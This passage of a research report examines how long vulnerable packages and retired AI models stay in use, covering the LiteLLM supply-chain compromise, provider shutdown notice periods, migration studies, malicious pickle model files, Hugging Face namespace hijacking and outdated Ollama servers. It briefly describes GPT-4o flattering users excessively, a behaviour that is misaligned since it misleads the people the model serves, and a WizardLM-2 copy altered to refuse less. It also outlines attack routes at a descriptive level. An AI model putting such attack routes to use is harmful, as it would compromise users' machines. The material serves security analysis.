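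Registries treat malware and vulnerable releases differently because the balance of harm is different. A malicious release can harm everyone who installs it and has no legitimate users. Rust's objection to yanking vulnerable releases applies even more strongly to deleting them, because deletion would break builds that never use the faulty code. Almost any old version is eventually found to have a flaw, so deleting every such version would also make much old software impossible to rebuild.

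Maven Central could stop downloads of vulnerable Log4j versions by deleting the files. Many of the builds that download them would then fail, and teams would have to choose a safe version or copy the old file from a colleague. No large registry has tried this with a popular vulnerable library, so it is unknown how many teams would do each. The closest evidence comes from the few Rust packages that replaced a library after a full yank.

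### LiteLLM, October 2026

LiteLLM does the job of the Python library in the bicycle shop's application. It lets a program call more than 100 model services through the same interface. It also comes as a server that stores a team's access keys for those services, so someone who breaks into it can get all the keys. Attackers got malicious versions of LiteLLM onto PyPI twice in 2026.

PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, gives the hours of exposure for the second attack. The account of the earlier cause comes from LiteLLM's own investigation, which Wang (2026) describes in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

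| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Attackers use a stolen token to publish malicious releases on PyPI |
| May | A master key ends up in a public code repository |
| October 21, 11:39 | Exposure to the malicious version 1.107.0 begins on PyPI |
| October 21, 11:46 | Exposure begins for the container images |
| October 21, 13:23 | Exposure ends on PyPI |
| October 21, 14:20 | Exposure ends for the container images |

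The attackers used the master key to obtain three GitHub tokens, which work like passwords for programs. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious change and to approve it. LiteLLM's normal release system then built, signed and published the result, so checking the signature would not have revealed anything wrong.

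The release was available on PyPI for 104 minutes. Projects that had pinned another version were safe, and even a one-day waiting period would have prevented installation. The container images, which package the program with everything it needs to run, were available for 154 minutes, including nearly an hour after the PyPI exposure ended. Three of the four affected image names, such as "latest", don't refer to a fixed version. Anyone who started a server from one of them could get the malicious release without choosing that version, and a waiting period in pip would not have prevented it.

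A company that built its own container image during those 104 minutes may still be starting servers from that image, whose name is not on any list of affected images. The file can also remain in a developer's local cache or on a company's internal mirror, which may keep serving it after PyPI has stopped. There seem to be no public figures on how many such copies exist or how long they last.

Replacing the package is not enough to clean a machine either. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malicious code used a startup hook. Python runs such a hook every time it starts, even if the program never uses LiteLLM. Users therefore had to delete the malicious files before reinstalling the previous version, 1.106.2, and then replace every password and key that the machine could reach.

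For malware like this, the time a version stays in use is a poor measure of the damage, since a single run can be enough to steal the keys, which keep working until somebody replaces them. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that earlier malicious releases of LiteLLM might have exposed keys and passwords from more than 2,500 organizations.

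### Legal duties and company blocks

Registries have no power over a company that ships an old component inside its own product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers such companies if they sell software or connected devices in the EU. Under the text adopted in 2024, a manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities in its product for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. Security updates must normally be free, and each must stay available for at least ten years. Where it suits the product, updates must install automatically unless the user opts out.

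These duties also cover components. The manufacturer must choose them carefully and report any flaw it finds in one to whoever maintains it. The act doesn't cover volunteers who publish code without any commercial activity, so nobody is obliged to repair parsejson itself, but a company that sells a product containing it would have to deal with the flaw. The bicycle shop has no such duty because it uses its assistant and doesn't sell it.

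Under the text, the duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting starts on September 11, 2026, and most other duties start on December 11, 2027, so there can't yet be data on whether the update rules shorten the use of unsafe versions. The rule on automatic installation seems the most promising, given the results for Reader and Flash. A duty to publish fixes addresses the smaller problem, since most vulnerable releases that people download already have a fix.

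A company can act sooner by controlling its own downloads. Many companies have their developers download packages through a proxy, an internal server that keeps copies of packages from the public registries. The company can set the proxy to refuse releases that are malicious, vulnerable or too new. One rule then covers hundreds of projects and their indirect dependencies, even when developers never read warnings. But like a yank, a block doesn't affect copies already in use.

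Blocks can also confuse developers. JFrog shows that when npm's waiting period rules out the only suitable release, the error message suggests the developer requested "a package version that doesn't exist". Developers who don't know about the rule may look for a way around it. JFrog and Sonatype both sell products that control downloads this way, but there seems to be no independent study comparing how long companies with and without a block keep using vulnerable versions.

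## Hosted models that the provider shuts down

The provider largely decides how long an unsafe hosted model stays in use, because customers have no copies of it. By contrast, a company that blocks an unsafe package still has the copies it installed earlier. After the provider announces a shutdown, the hosted model stays in use for the notice period, plus any time another company keeps serving it afterward.

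### Announcement, notice and shutdown

A provider normally announces a model's retirement, emails the customers who use it, and keeps serving it until the shutdown date. This notice period is longest for generally available models, which are full releases, and shortest for previews.

| Provider | Minimum notice promised | Notice in recent cases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialized variants and image models, as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5: 183 days. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 92 days |
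| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days. Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Google | Two weeks for previews. Other models get an "earliest" shutdown date at release | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 103 days. Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 11 days |

The notice rule for Google's previews comes from Kim. The day counts are calculated from the providers' own lists.

Providers sometimes give less notice than they promise. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. That is half the six months' notice it promises for generally available models. OpenAI doesn't say in its list whether its exception for safety or compliance applied. Google gave 11 days' notice for the preview of Gemini 3 Pro, and in June it gave 15 days' notice for three Veo video models whose names don't mark them as previews.

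Anthropic has kept to its minimum notice period, but it used to give more notice. It gave 181 days for Claude 2 in 2025, and has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025. It also lists an earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release.

### Redirecting requests to a newer model

Google often redirects requests for an old model to a newer one instead of letting them fail. On October 8, 2026, it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had been generally available for eight weeks, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning.

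Google retired Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash more slowly. On September 18 it closed the 2.5 models to anyone who had not actively used them before, which is roughly what yanking does to a package. It deprecated Pro and Flash on November 2 and redirected their requests to a new model from December 1, according to the release notes that Releasebot reproduces. Customers pay the new model's prices. Google warned them that the new model doesn't accept some of the old settings, so a redirected request can still fail.

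Redirecting requests from an unsafe model to a new one can end all use of the unsafe model within a day while most applications keep working, which is a large advantage over an ordinary shutdown. It has the same drawbacks as a floating version range, but customers can't avoid them by pinning the old version. The new model's answers may differ in ways that nobody has tested in a customer's application. Redirecting also doesn't improve safety if the new model has the same fault.

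### Whether cloud resellers serve a model for longer

Some resellers still list a model after its developer has retired it. Google Cloud listed Claude 3 Haiku for four months after Anthropic retired it. Resellers also sometimes retire a model before its developer does. Microsoft retired the October 2024 version of gpt-4o-realtime-preview, a voice model, from its Azure cloud on March 26, 2025. OpenAI shut it down on October 10, according to a list that a user posted in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. For o1-preview and gpt-4.5-preview, the two companies' dates were the same.

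Customers find these separate schedules confusing. Patel (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum whether GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT also applied to Azure. According to the accepted answer, Azure's date was March 31, 2026, more than six weeks after ChatGPT's. Some versions of GPT-4o were to stay available through OpenAI's own programming interface (API) until the following January. In another forum question, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer had found a retirement date of October 20, 2026 for Google's cloud platform but none for its Gemini API.

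Smaller resellers may give less warning than the model's maker. DigitalOcean gives customers 14 days' notice before it retires a model, though it may adjust this to match Anthropic's and OpenAI's schedules. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown. The known extensions last only months, while some vulnerable packages have stayed in use for years.

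### The shutdown of October 23, 2026

OpenAI gave 184 days' notice of its largest shutdown so far. The shutdown covered GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and several other models, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of some of them. Four days after the shutdown, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that it had taken place and that applications still using the old model names had to change them. Nobody seems to have published how many applications failed.

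OpenAI's e-mail announcing the shutdown listed a model that had already been shut down. It also listed a text-embedding model that was staying available, which the company had to correct. Several users objected to losing fine-tuned models that they had spent a long time adjusting. One wrote that, because of the shutdown, they would turn to open-weight models or another company's models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again.

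Fine-tuned models sometimes outlasted their base models. According to the forum user's list, OpenAI shut down the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024 but kept serving customers' fine-tuned versions of it for more than two years longer, until October 2026.

Providers can also change announced shutdown dates. In the same e-mail, OpenAI said that it would shut down a speech model from March 2025, gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, on July 23, 2026. Users complained that the newer version didn't follow instructions properly. OpenAI's list in November gave the old version's shutdown date as January 6, 2027, so OpenAI seems to have postponed the shutdown by more than five months. It has not said whether the complaints were the reason.

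### When developers switch

Kim measured how developers respond to a retirement by searching GitHub for commits whose messages name a retired model or service together with a word such as "deprecated" or "migrate". The search covered 2024 to September 2026, so it ended before the October shutdown, and returned 22,555 commits from 17,703 repositories. Kim then narrowed them down:

1. Kim compiled the official announcement and shutdown dates of 46 retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. (Google's list had no announcement dates.)
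2. A program matched each commit to a retirement and dropped those that didn't move away from the retired model. This left 5,139 commits.
3. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that were already off, and Kim used them to measure timing.
4. Two people independently read a sample of 300 matched commits and judged whether each was a real migration.

Only 62% of the sampled commits were real migrations. Most of the others updated a list of models or mentioned a model's name for another reason. These false matches were more common among commits from before a shutdown, so including them overstates the share of migrations made on time.

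Kim corrected for this by weighting each group of commits by its share of real migrations. This raised the estimated share of migrations made after the shutdown from 72% to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose 72 of 100 matched commits came after the shutdown, and 70% of those and 40% of the other 28 were real migrations. That leaves about 50 migrations after the shutdown and 11 before it, so 82% came after.

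The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the migrations that came after the shutdown, only 9% came within a week and 27% within a month, while 45% took more than three months. The 39-day median seems to come from the uncorrected data, because it is consistent with 72% of migrations being late. If 82% were late and the pace after the shutdown were the same, the median would be closer to two months.

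A late migration does not necessarily mean that the application was broken all that time. Of the real migrations after a shutdown, the two readers classed 40% as repairs to something in use, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure, and 14% as tidying of model lists. Some developers had probably stopped using the model earlier and only later removed its name from the code. Combined with the 82%, these shares suggest that about a third of all migrations repaired an application that had stopped working.

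In 14 of 180 real migrations, the failure was hard to notice because the program had caught the error and carried on with an empty result, an apology or a made-up answer. One application for identifying breeds had answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

The study leaves out applications that never migrated and those that changed models without naming the old one in the commit message. Including applications whose code still names a model that has been shut down would raise the share that had not migrated by the shutdown above 82%. The study also covers only public code on GitHub. A company with paying customers may read a provider's e-mails more carefully, although popularity made no difference within the sample. The share that had not migrated by the shutdown was between 80% and 82% both for projects with no stars and for those with more than 100.

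### How hard the switch is

Most migrations were small, with a median of two files changed and 14 lines added. In 94% of them, developers edited source code and not just settings or documentation, which Kim takes as a sign that the model's name was written into the program. About a quarter of migrations had to change the name in three or more files. The median number of added lines rose with the complexity of the application, from 6 for programs that only sent prompts to nearly 700 for those that used a fine-tuned model.

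Developers migrated simple applications no earlier than complicated ones. In programs that only sent prompts, 73% of migrations came after the shutdown, compared with 65% in programs that used fine-tuned models. In the earlier study of deprecated npm releases, by contrast, users switched much more often when the replacement was easy. Perhaps developers see no reason to migrate early when they expect it to take only a few minutes.

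Only 3% of the migrations were in code that already had an abstraction layer between the program and the providers, such as LiteLLM, which should make switching easier. Of those, 70% were late, about the same share as for the rest. Developers with a layer changed a median of four files and added a median of 20 lines, while those without one changed two files and added 8 lines. Kim concludes that a layer makes the fix smaller, but these medians don't show that. They don't show that a layer makes the work harder either, because programs with one are probably larger to begin with.

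Kim found 85 projects that had gone through two or more retirements. Their developers were no more likely to meet the deadline after the first retirement, with 73% of migrations late the first time and 73% late afterwards. They did make repairs sooner, as the median fell from 45 days after the shutdown to 22.

Providers also lose few customers when they retire a model. Among the migrations that named a new model, 8% moved to a different provider and another 16% added a second provider alongside the first. A provider therefore has little reason to fear losing many developers by withdrawing an unsafe model.

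### What longer notice changes

The late share was 89% for Anthropic's models, 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. Anthropic gave the shortest notice of the three in most of these cases, and Kim estimated the effect of notice with a logistic regression, which models the odds that a migration comes after the shutdown. In the corrected data, the coefficient for the natural logarithm of the notice in days is −1.36. Starting from 89% late at 60 days' notice, the odds at 180 days are

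$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.89}{0.11} \cdot e^{-1.36\,\ln(180/60)} \approx 8.1 \cdot 0.22 \approx 1.8$$

so *p*, the late share, is about 64%. Tripling the notice would bring forward the migrations of about 25 developers in every 100.

This estimate is much less certain than the regression's p-value (below 0.001) suggests. The regression treats commits from different projects as independent, but everyone who used the same model got the same notice, so the effective sample size is only 13, the number of retirements. Across those 13, the correlation between notice and lateness has a p-value of 0.06.

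The formula also fits individual retirements badly, as Kim's uncorrected figures for each show:

| Retired model or service | Notice | Late share observed | Late share from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 days | 79% | 89% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 days | 98% | 77% |
| gpt-4-turbo-preview | 181 days | 59% | 64% |
| gpt-4-vision-preview | 183 days | 97% | 64% |
| Assistants API | 365 days | 14% | 41% |

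Much of the apparent effect comes from the last row, the Assistants API. This was a service for building assistants, not a model, and leaving it meant rewriting part of the program. Kim points out that this may have encouraged people to plan ahead. Among the other 11 retirements for which Kim lists both notice and lateness, the rank correlation between the two weakens to about −0.3, which could easily be chance.

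For models alone, six months' notice may not reduce late migrations much more than two months' notice does. OpenAI gave about six months' notice for its DALL-E image models, gpt-4-turbo-preview, o1-mini and gpt-4-vision-preview. Before correction, 81% of all migrations away from these models were late, compared with 86% for Anthropic's models. Longer notice probably helps, but by less than the formula implies.

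A firm date may matter as well. In the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, developers made 25 times as many migrations as in a typical week before them. Google postponed its shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1, 2026. Developers had been leaving at a steady 23 to 29 migrations a week since February, and migrations hardly rose after the shutdown. Kim could not tell whether Google had turned the model off gradually or whether the sampled projects depended on it less.

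A longer notice period doesn't help developers who never see the notice. Several developers in Kim's data learned of a retirement only when their requests failed, and an e-mail may go to a contractor who set up the account and has since left. Kim suggests putting the warning in the model's responses, where the running program can record it. OpenAI has added the shutdown date to the model information that a program can request, but developers still have to write code to check it.

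### Notice for an unsafe model

A long notice period spares customers an outage but keeps an unsafe model running longer. Kim's estimates can be used to roughly estimate this tradeoff, assuming that customers who switch early do so evenly over the notice period and that all the others use the model until the last day.

| | 60 days' notice | 180 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who switch before the shutdown | 11% | 36% |
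| Average further use of the model per application | 57 days | 148 days |

The longer notice keeps the average application on the old model for about 91 more days, and 25 more developers in every 100 switch in time. If 40% of late migrations are repairs, that prevents about ten broken applications per 100. This is worthwhile for customers if the model is being retired only to free up computers. But if it gives dangerous medical advice, 100 applications would keep giving that advice for about three more months so that ten could avoid an outage. The trade-off is worse if notice has less effect than the formula predicts.

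Announcing the retirement without setting a date would be even worse. If 11% of developers leave in 60 days and the rest keep leaving at the same rate, half will have left after about a year (60 / log₂(1/0.89) ≈ 357 days). Most developers seem to switch only when their requests fail, just as the Rust developers in the study of yanked libraries acted when their builds failed.

OpenAI's safety exception lets it avoid this delay. Anthropic's published rules contain no such exception to the 60 days, although the company could presumably act faster in an emergency. Any of the three could reduce the conflict by redirecting requests to a safer model, which would stop the unsafe answers without stopping the application.

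### GPT-4o, withdrawn and restored

GPT-4o has been through both a quick withdrawal for bad behaviour and a reversal after users objected.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 25, 2025 | OpenAI releases an update that makes GPT-4o in ChatGPT flatter its users excessively |
| April 28, 2025 | OpenAI begins to restore the previous version |
| August 2025 | OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then brings it back for paying users within days |
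| January 29, 2026 | OpenAI announces that GPT-4o will leave ChatGPT |
| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |
| April 3, 2026 | Business and education customers lose it in their custom versions of ChatGPT |
| October 23, 2026 | OpenAI's API stops serving the May 2024 version |
| January 14, 2027 | Planned end of the remaining versions in the API |

The April 2025 rollback took only days because OpenAI still had the earlier version and could restore it without users having to do anything. The update was also only three days old, so few users had become attached to it. Redirecting users to an older version in this way is probably the quickest remedy for unsafe behaviour in a hosted model, as long as the older version doesn't have the same fault.

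Removing the whole model was much harder. Willison (2025) noted that ChatGPT users got no deprecation period when GPT-5 arrived. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users and to give "plenty of notice" before any later removal. OpenAI eventually gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before removing it.

By then, according to Fortune (2026), 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day, possibly about 100,000 people. Some said they preferred it to GPT-5.2, the newest model at the time, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage close relationships with the chatbot. For these users, the safety measures were a reason not to switch. VentureBeat describes a critic who saw the campaign to keep GPT-4o as evidence of a problem with the model, because it had pleased people so well that they resisted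 its retirement.

It isn't clear how much safety had to do with GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT, and OpenAI continued to offer the model to software developers. Even so, the case shows that a provider may keep a model available for months after first trying to remove it, even though it could end all use in a day. The planned end of GPT-4o in the API comes about 17 months after OpenAI first tried to remove the model. Unlike users of an old package, who can keep running their own copies, ChatGPT's users had to persuade OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available, which it did for about six months.

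### Research that relied on retired models

Shutdowns also end harmless uses. Researchers can't repeat an experiment on a model once the provider has turned it off. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, measured how common this is in research on language processing. They used a language model to extract the names of the models used in 74,029 papers from 2018 to 2026. In a sample of 100 papers that they checked by hand, 94.6% of the names were correct. They looked up the models' status as of June 2026.

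| Papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20,575 | 100% |
| Used at least one version since deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| Used at least one version since shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Every such model since shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The figures for shutdowns are already too low because GPT-4, which 6,513 of the papers named, was still running in June but was shut down in October.

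Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version. Where a paper said only "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues used the retirement date of the whole family. They call their results lower bounds because they could not match many other mentions, such as "ChatGPT", to any version. But using a family's date could also make the results too high. The versions of GPT-4o have two shutdown dates, nearly three months apart, and a paper that names only GPT-4o could have used either version.

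The 71.6% measures past reliance and is almost no evidence of present use. Most of these researchers finished their experiments before the paper came out and may never have sent the model another request. Deprecation is a problem for anyone who wants to check their results, whereas the bicycle shop's assistant is still using a deprecated model to answer customers.

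## Downloaded model weights and the software that runs them

The bicycle shop's second model, which it downloaded to its own server, has no shutdown date. It will give the same answers in ten years if the shop still has a machine that can run it.

Like downloaded model weights, an installed software package keeps working after it is deprecated, but its installer may install a patched version the next time it runs. Model makers usually publish an improved model under a new name, such as Llama 3.1 after Llama 3, so code that uses the old name keeps loading the old model. Anyone who has the weights can also upload them again, with or without changes.

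### WizardLM-2 after its withdrawal

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a family of language models called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later. They apologised in a post on Hugging Face for missing toxicity testing, a required step. By then several people had downloaded the weights and uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

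Some of the copies are hard to recognise:

- amazingvince's *Not-WizardLM-2-7B* is a copy on Hugging Face that has collected 88 likes.
- OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* explains that OctoAI, a hosting company, had launched the largest model just before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI's customers saw it under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". The company ran its own toxicity test.
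- A user called ukung uploaded at least nine compressed versions of the smallest model. Protect AI, a company that checks model files for malicious code, lists them as "never scanned".
- Featherless' *WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated* (2024) offers a version that somebody altered so that it refuses fewer requests. It dates from May 23, more than five weeks after the withdrawal.

Microsoft withdrew the model because nobody had tested it, so the withdrawal doesn't show that it was more harmful than similar models. The altered version is probably the least safe, and it exists only because the weights were public for those few hours. There seem to be no figures on how many people use the copies.

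Civitai, a site for sharing image models, made a much larger withdrawal when it changed its rules and deleted at least 50,000 models that imitate real people, nearly all of them women. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that people re-uploaded such models to Hugging Face under names like "LORA" and "Test model". If all 5,000 models on Hugging Face came from the deleted set, at most a tenth of that set reappeared there. The deletion probably made most of these models harder to get, unless they moved to places that nobody searched.

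Civitai identifies each file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. A registry could use a list of these hashes to recognise exact copies under any name. But changing a single number in a file changes its hash, so the list would miss compressed or retrained versions.

### Derivatives of a base model

Many people use an altered version of a model rather than the original. They may fine-tune the original, merge it with another model by combining their weights, or quantize it, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it fits on a smaller machine. Quantizing is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, including its faults. Fine-tuning and merging can remove faults or add them, so someone has to test the result to find out which faults it has.

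*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Of these, 18 came directly from IBM's model, including 13 quantized versions. Two of the 18 were fine-tuned models that other people altered again, and the remaining 128 derivatives all descended from those two. The trees include only relationships that uploaders declared, so a copy uploaded as "Test model" with no declared parent would not appear in them.

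A maker who discovers a fault can add a warning to the model card, the page that describes the model. The warning doesn't appear on the cards of existing derivatives, and the cards of new derivatives may also omit it. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording indicates they were generated automatically. They didn't examine warnings specifically.

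Altered versions of a model can be downloaded more often than the original. According to *Darwin Family* (2026), a group of reasoning models made by merging others had about 33,000 downloads of its official files by April 22, 2026, and about 64,000 of versions from other people, mostly quantized ones. If the makers had deleted their own files that day, the versions behind two thirds of the downloads would have stayed online. This is one small family, but three groups that mainly repackage other people's models received more than 22% of the downloads of all models created in the year to August 2025 (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 2025).

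### How long old models stay in use

Longpre and colleagues analyzed Hugging Face's full download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 2.2 billion downloads. They counted only one download per user per day, so that a machine fetching the same file all day would not dominate the results. Models from before 2023 still had a surprisingly large share of downloads. The researchers attribute this to old automatic processes that keep loading models nobody really uses. For example, an automatic test for vLLM, a program for running models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M.

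To get around this, the researchers counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. That makes sense for measuring which models are popular, but it excludes every download of an older model, whether it comes from an automatic test or from a company that still uses the model for real work.

The filter also counts a new upload of an old model as a new model. Two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, are among the ten most downloaded models listed as created between August 2024 and August 2025. Together they have 3.5% of the downloads in that group, more than the 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded model.

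The same study allows a rough estimate of how long a model stays popular. The researchers listed the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, which makes 53,000 places, and only 2,875 different models filled them. On average, a model therefore spent about 18 weeks on the list:

$$\frac{200 \cdot 265}{2{,}875} \approx 18.4$$

The average combines models that were popular for a week or two with others that may have stayed popular for years. Like other download figures, it doesn't count people who already have a copy.

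Models stay in use longer when measured by their appearance in research papers. Dong and colleagues looked at language processing papers published since 2023 from the 20 countries and regions that contributed most. In 14 of those places, more papers used models from the BERT era, which began in 2018, than used either newer open-weight models or closed ones. Researchers often include old models for comparison, so this doesn't mean that businesses are equally slow to change.

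The best data on which models people have on their machines come from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*. For 293 days, the security researchers scanned the internet for computers running Ollama, a popular program for using downloaded models, and recorded which models each one offered. The Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families ranked first, second and third by every measure, and this order stayed stable as the number of computers grew. Between March and the last months of the year, the average number of models per computer rose from three to four. People seem to add new models without deleting the old ones, though they may not use every model they keep.

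### From pickle to safetensors

The best measurements of how slowly people replace something unsafe come from model file formats. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that some of these instructions import a function and call it. A harmless file might call a function that turns stored numbers back into weights, but an attacker's file can call one that runs commands on the computer as soon as somebody loads the model.

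Programmers have publicly discussed this danger since 2011. In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that holds only the weights, so a file can't make the program loading it call a function.

Over about two years, Kellas and colleagues checked ten times which model formats were used in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, two and a half years after safetensors appeared, 44.9% of these repositories still contained pickle files and 21% contained only pickle files. (The paper also gives a count of 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27% of that month's 16,661, not 21%.) The 2024 study *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* found 59% of 22,834 model files in unsafe formats. But it also counted formats such as ONNX as unsafe, and Kellas and colleagues know of no real attacks that use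 those formats.

Repositories with pickle files had 2.1 billion monthly downloads in March 2025. About 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and the data don't show which file each user loaded. The 400 million monthly downloads from repositories with only pickle files are therefore the more reliable measure of pickle use.

These shares can't be used to calculate a half-life, because the number of popular repositories grew sevenfold during the study and the shares mostly reflect which format the makers of new models chose. Monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising when the study ended. Most pickle files are harmless, so these figures measure how many people use a risky format, not how many have loaded a malicious model.

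Hugging Face tried to speed up the move from pickle to safetensors with a tool that converts a model and offers the new file to its owner in a pull request. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) reports that 83.5% of these pull requests remained unmerged. Maintainers in the study by Mohayeji and colleagues merged 57% of Dependabot's security updates, but those updates were for active projects with a known flaw. Many model owners probably publish a model once and never return to it. Owners who accept the new file often keep the pickle file as well, for users with older code.

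PyTorch, the library that most models use, instead changed the program that loads the files. In late 2022 it added a restricted loader that calls only functions on an approved list, and about two years later it made this loader the default. Anyone who installs a recent PyTorch gets the protection without replacing any models. The restricted loader could open all the models in about 85% of a sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories.

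The other 219 repositories, with 79.6 million downloads a month, had at least one model that needs a function not on the list. Some libraries, such as the language library flair, switch the protection off so that their models keep working. One of flair's models has more than a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues propose creating a separate list of allowed functions for each library. In a test, their program stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones.

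### When a stranger registers an old name

Code usually requests a model from Hugging Face by the owner's account name followed by the model's name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that after an owner deletes an account, anybody can register the same name and upload a different model to the old address.

If the owner of a Hugging Face account deletes it and its models, code that requests a model fails until somebody takes over the account name. The failure gives developers a chance to notice. If the owner first transfers the models to another account, Hugging Face redirects the requests and the code keeps working. If a stranger then registers the old name, the redirect ends and the same code downloads the stranger's model without interruption.

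Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, which both offered models whose owners had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. For each platform, they registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their computers, and deployed it. This gave them access to the machine that ran the model. They also found thousands of public code repositories that name a model whose address a stranger could claim. Their evidence comes from their own tests, not real attacks.

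Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has checked its catalogue daily and blocked models whose owner no longer exists. Developers can protect themselves by pinning a model to an exact revision, which a stranger's new repository would not contain, or by keeping their own copy. As with packages, both methods also block later corrections.

The maker of an unsafe model can therefore make matters worse by deleting the whole account. Deleting the files and keeping the account is safer.

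### Old versions of Ollama on the open internet

Model weights need a program to run them, such as Ollama or vLLM. Developers can fix a security flaw in that program with an ordinary software update, which doesn't change the model.

Researchers can measure the use of old Ollama versions remotely because many people leave the software open to the internet. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. *InferD* (2026) notes that the documented way to share it with other users is to make it accept requests from the whole network, and that the owner must add any protection. Ollama has no password system, and its maintainers have rejected requests for one since 2023, advising users to control access with another program placed in front of it.

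LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 exposed computers running Ollama in February. Roughly 1,000 of them, or 8%, still ran a version with a serious flaw from 2024, more than a year earlier. An attacker can tell one of these computers to download a model from the attacker's own server, with a file path in a field that should contain only a hash. Ollama then writes the attacker's file to that path, which can give the attacker full control of the program's environment. Software for this attack is publicly available.

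The other scans are weaker evidence. kelaenderkoe's *Vulnerable Ollama instances*, apparently a copy of another security company's analysis, found that 2.6% of 1,000 computers had one flaw from 2024 and 7.4% had another with a 2025 identifier. Its estimated totals for all of Ollama, scaled up from these figures, are inconsistent with each other. Malware Patrol's *Over 14,000 Ollama Instances Exposed to the Internet* reports that only about 7% of a sample of 4,400 ran the latest stable release, while 13% ran version 0.5.7. The 7% figure shows how few owners update promptly, although an outdated version is not always vulnerable.

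The 8% that LeakIX found is not the share of owners who failed to update. People who install Ollama after a fix normally get a safe version, so new installations lower the vulnerable share even if nobody updates an old one. Suppose there were *N*₀ computers when the fix came out and there are *N* now. If all the original ones are still online and a share *S* of them still run the old version, a scan finds the vulnerable share

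$$v = S \cdot \frac{N_0}{N}$$

If the number of computers had tripled since the fix (an invented figure), 8% would mean that 24% of the original owners had not updated.

Nobody knows how much the number of open installations has really grown, because the totals depend heavily on the method. Insecure Stack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that a search found 1,139 in September 2025 and that the same search found more than 25,000 in April 2026, but part of the increase came from better detection by the search engine. SentinelLABS counted 175,108 over 293 days, but saw 36% of them only once. About 23,000 appeared repeatedly and accounted for most of the observations. An old version does the most harm on these long-running machines. Nearly half of all the computers counted offered models that can call tools.

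Some of these hosts are decoys that security researchers set up to observe attackers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports that more than 70% of the hosts in one of Amazon's networks offered at least 49 different services, which real servers rarely do. After Censys removed such hosts from all networks, about 10,600 remained. Decoys may imitate old versions on purpose, which could inflate the share of hosts that appear vulnerable.

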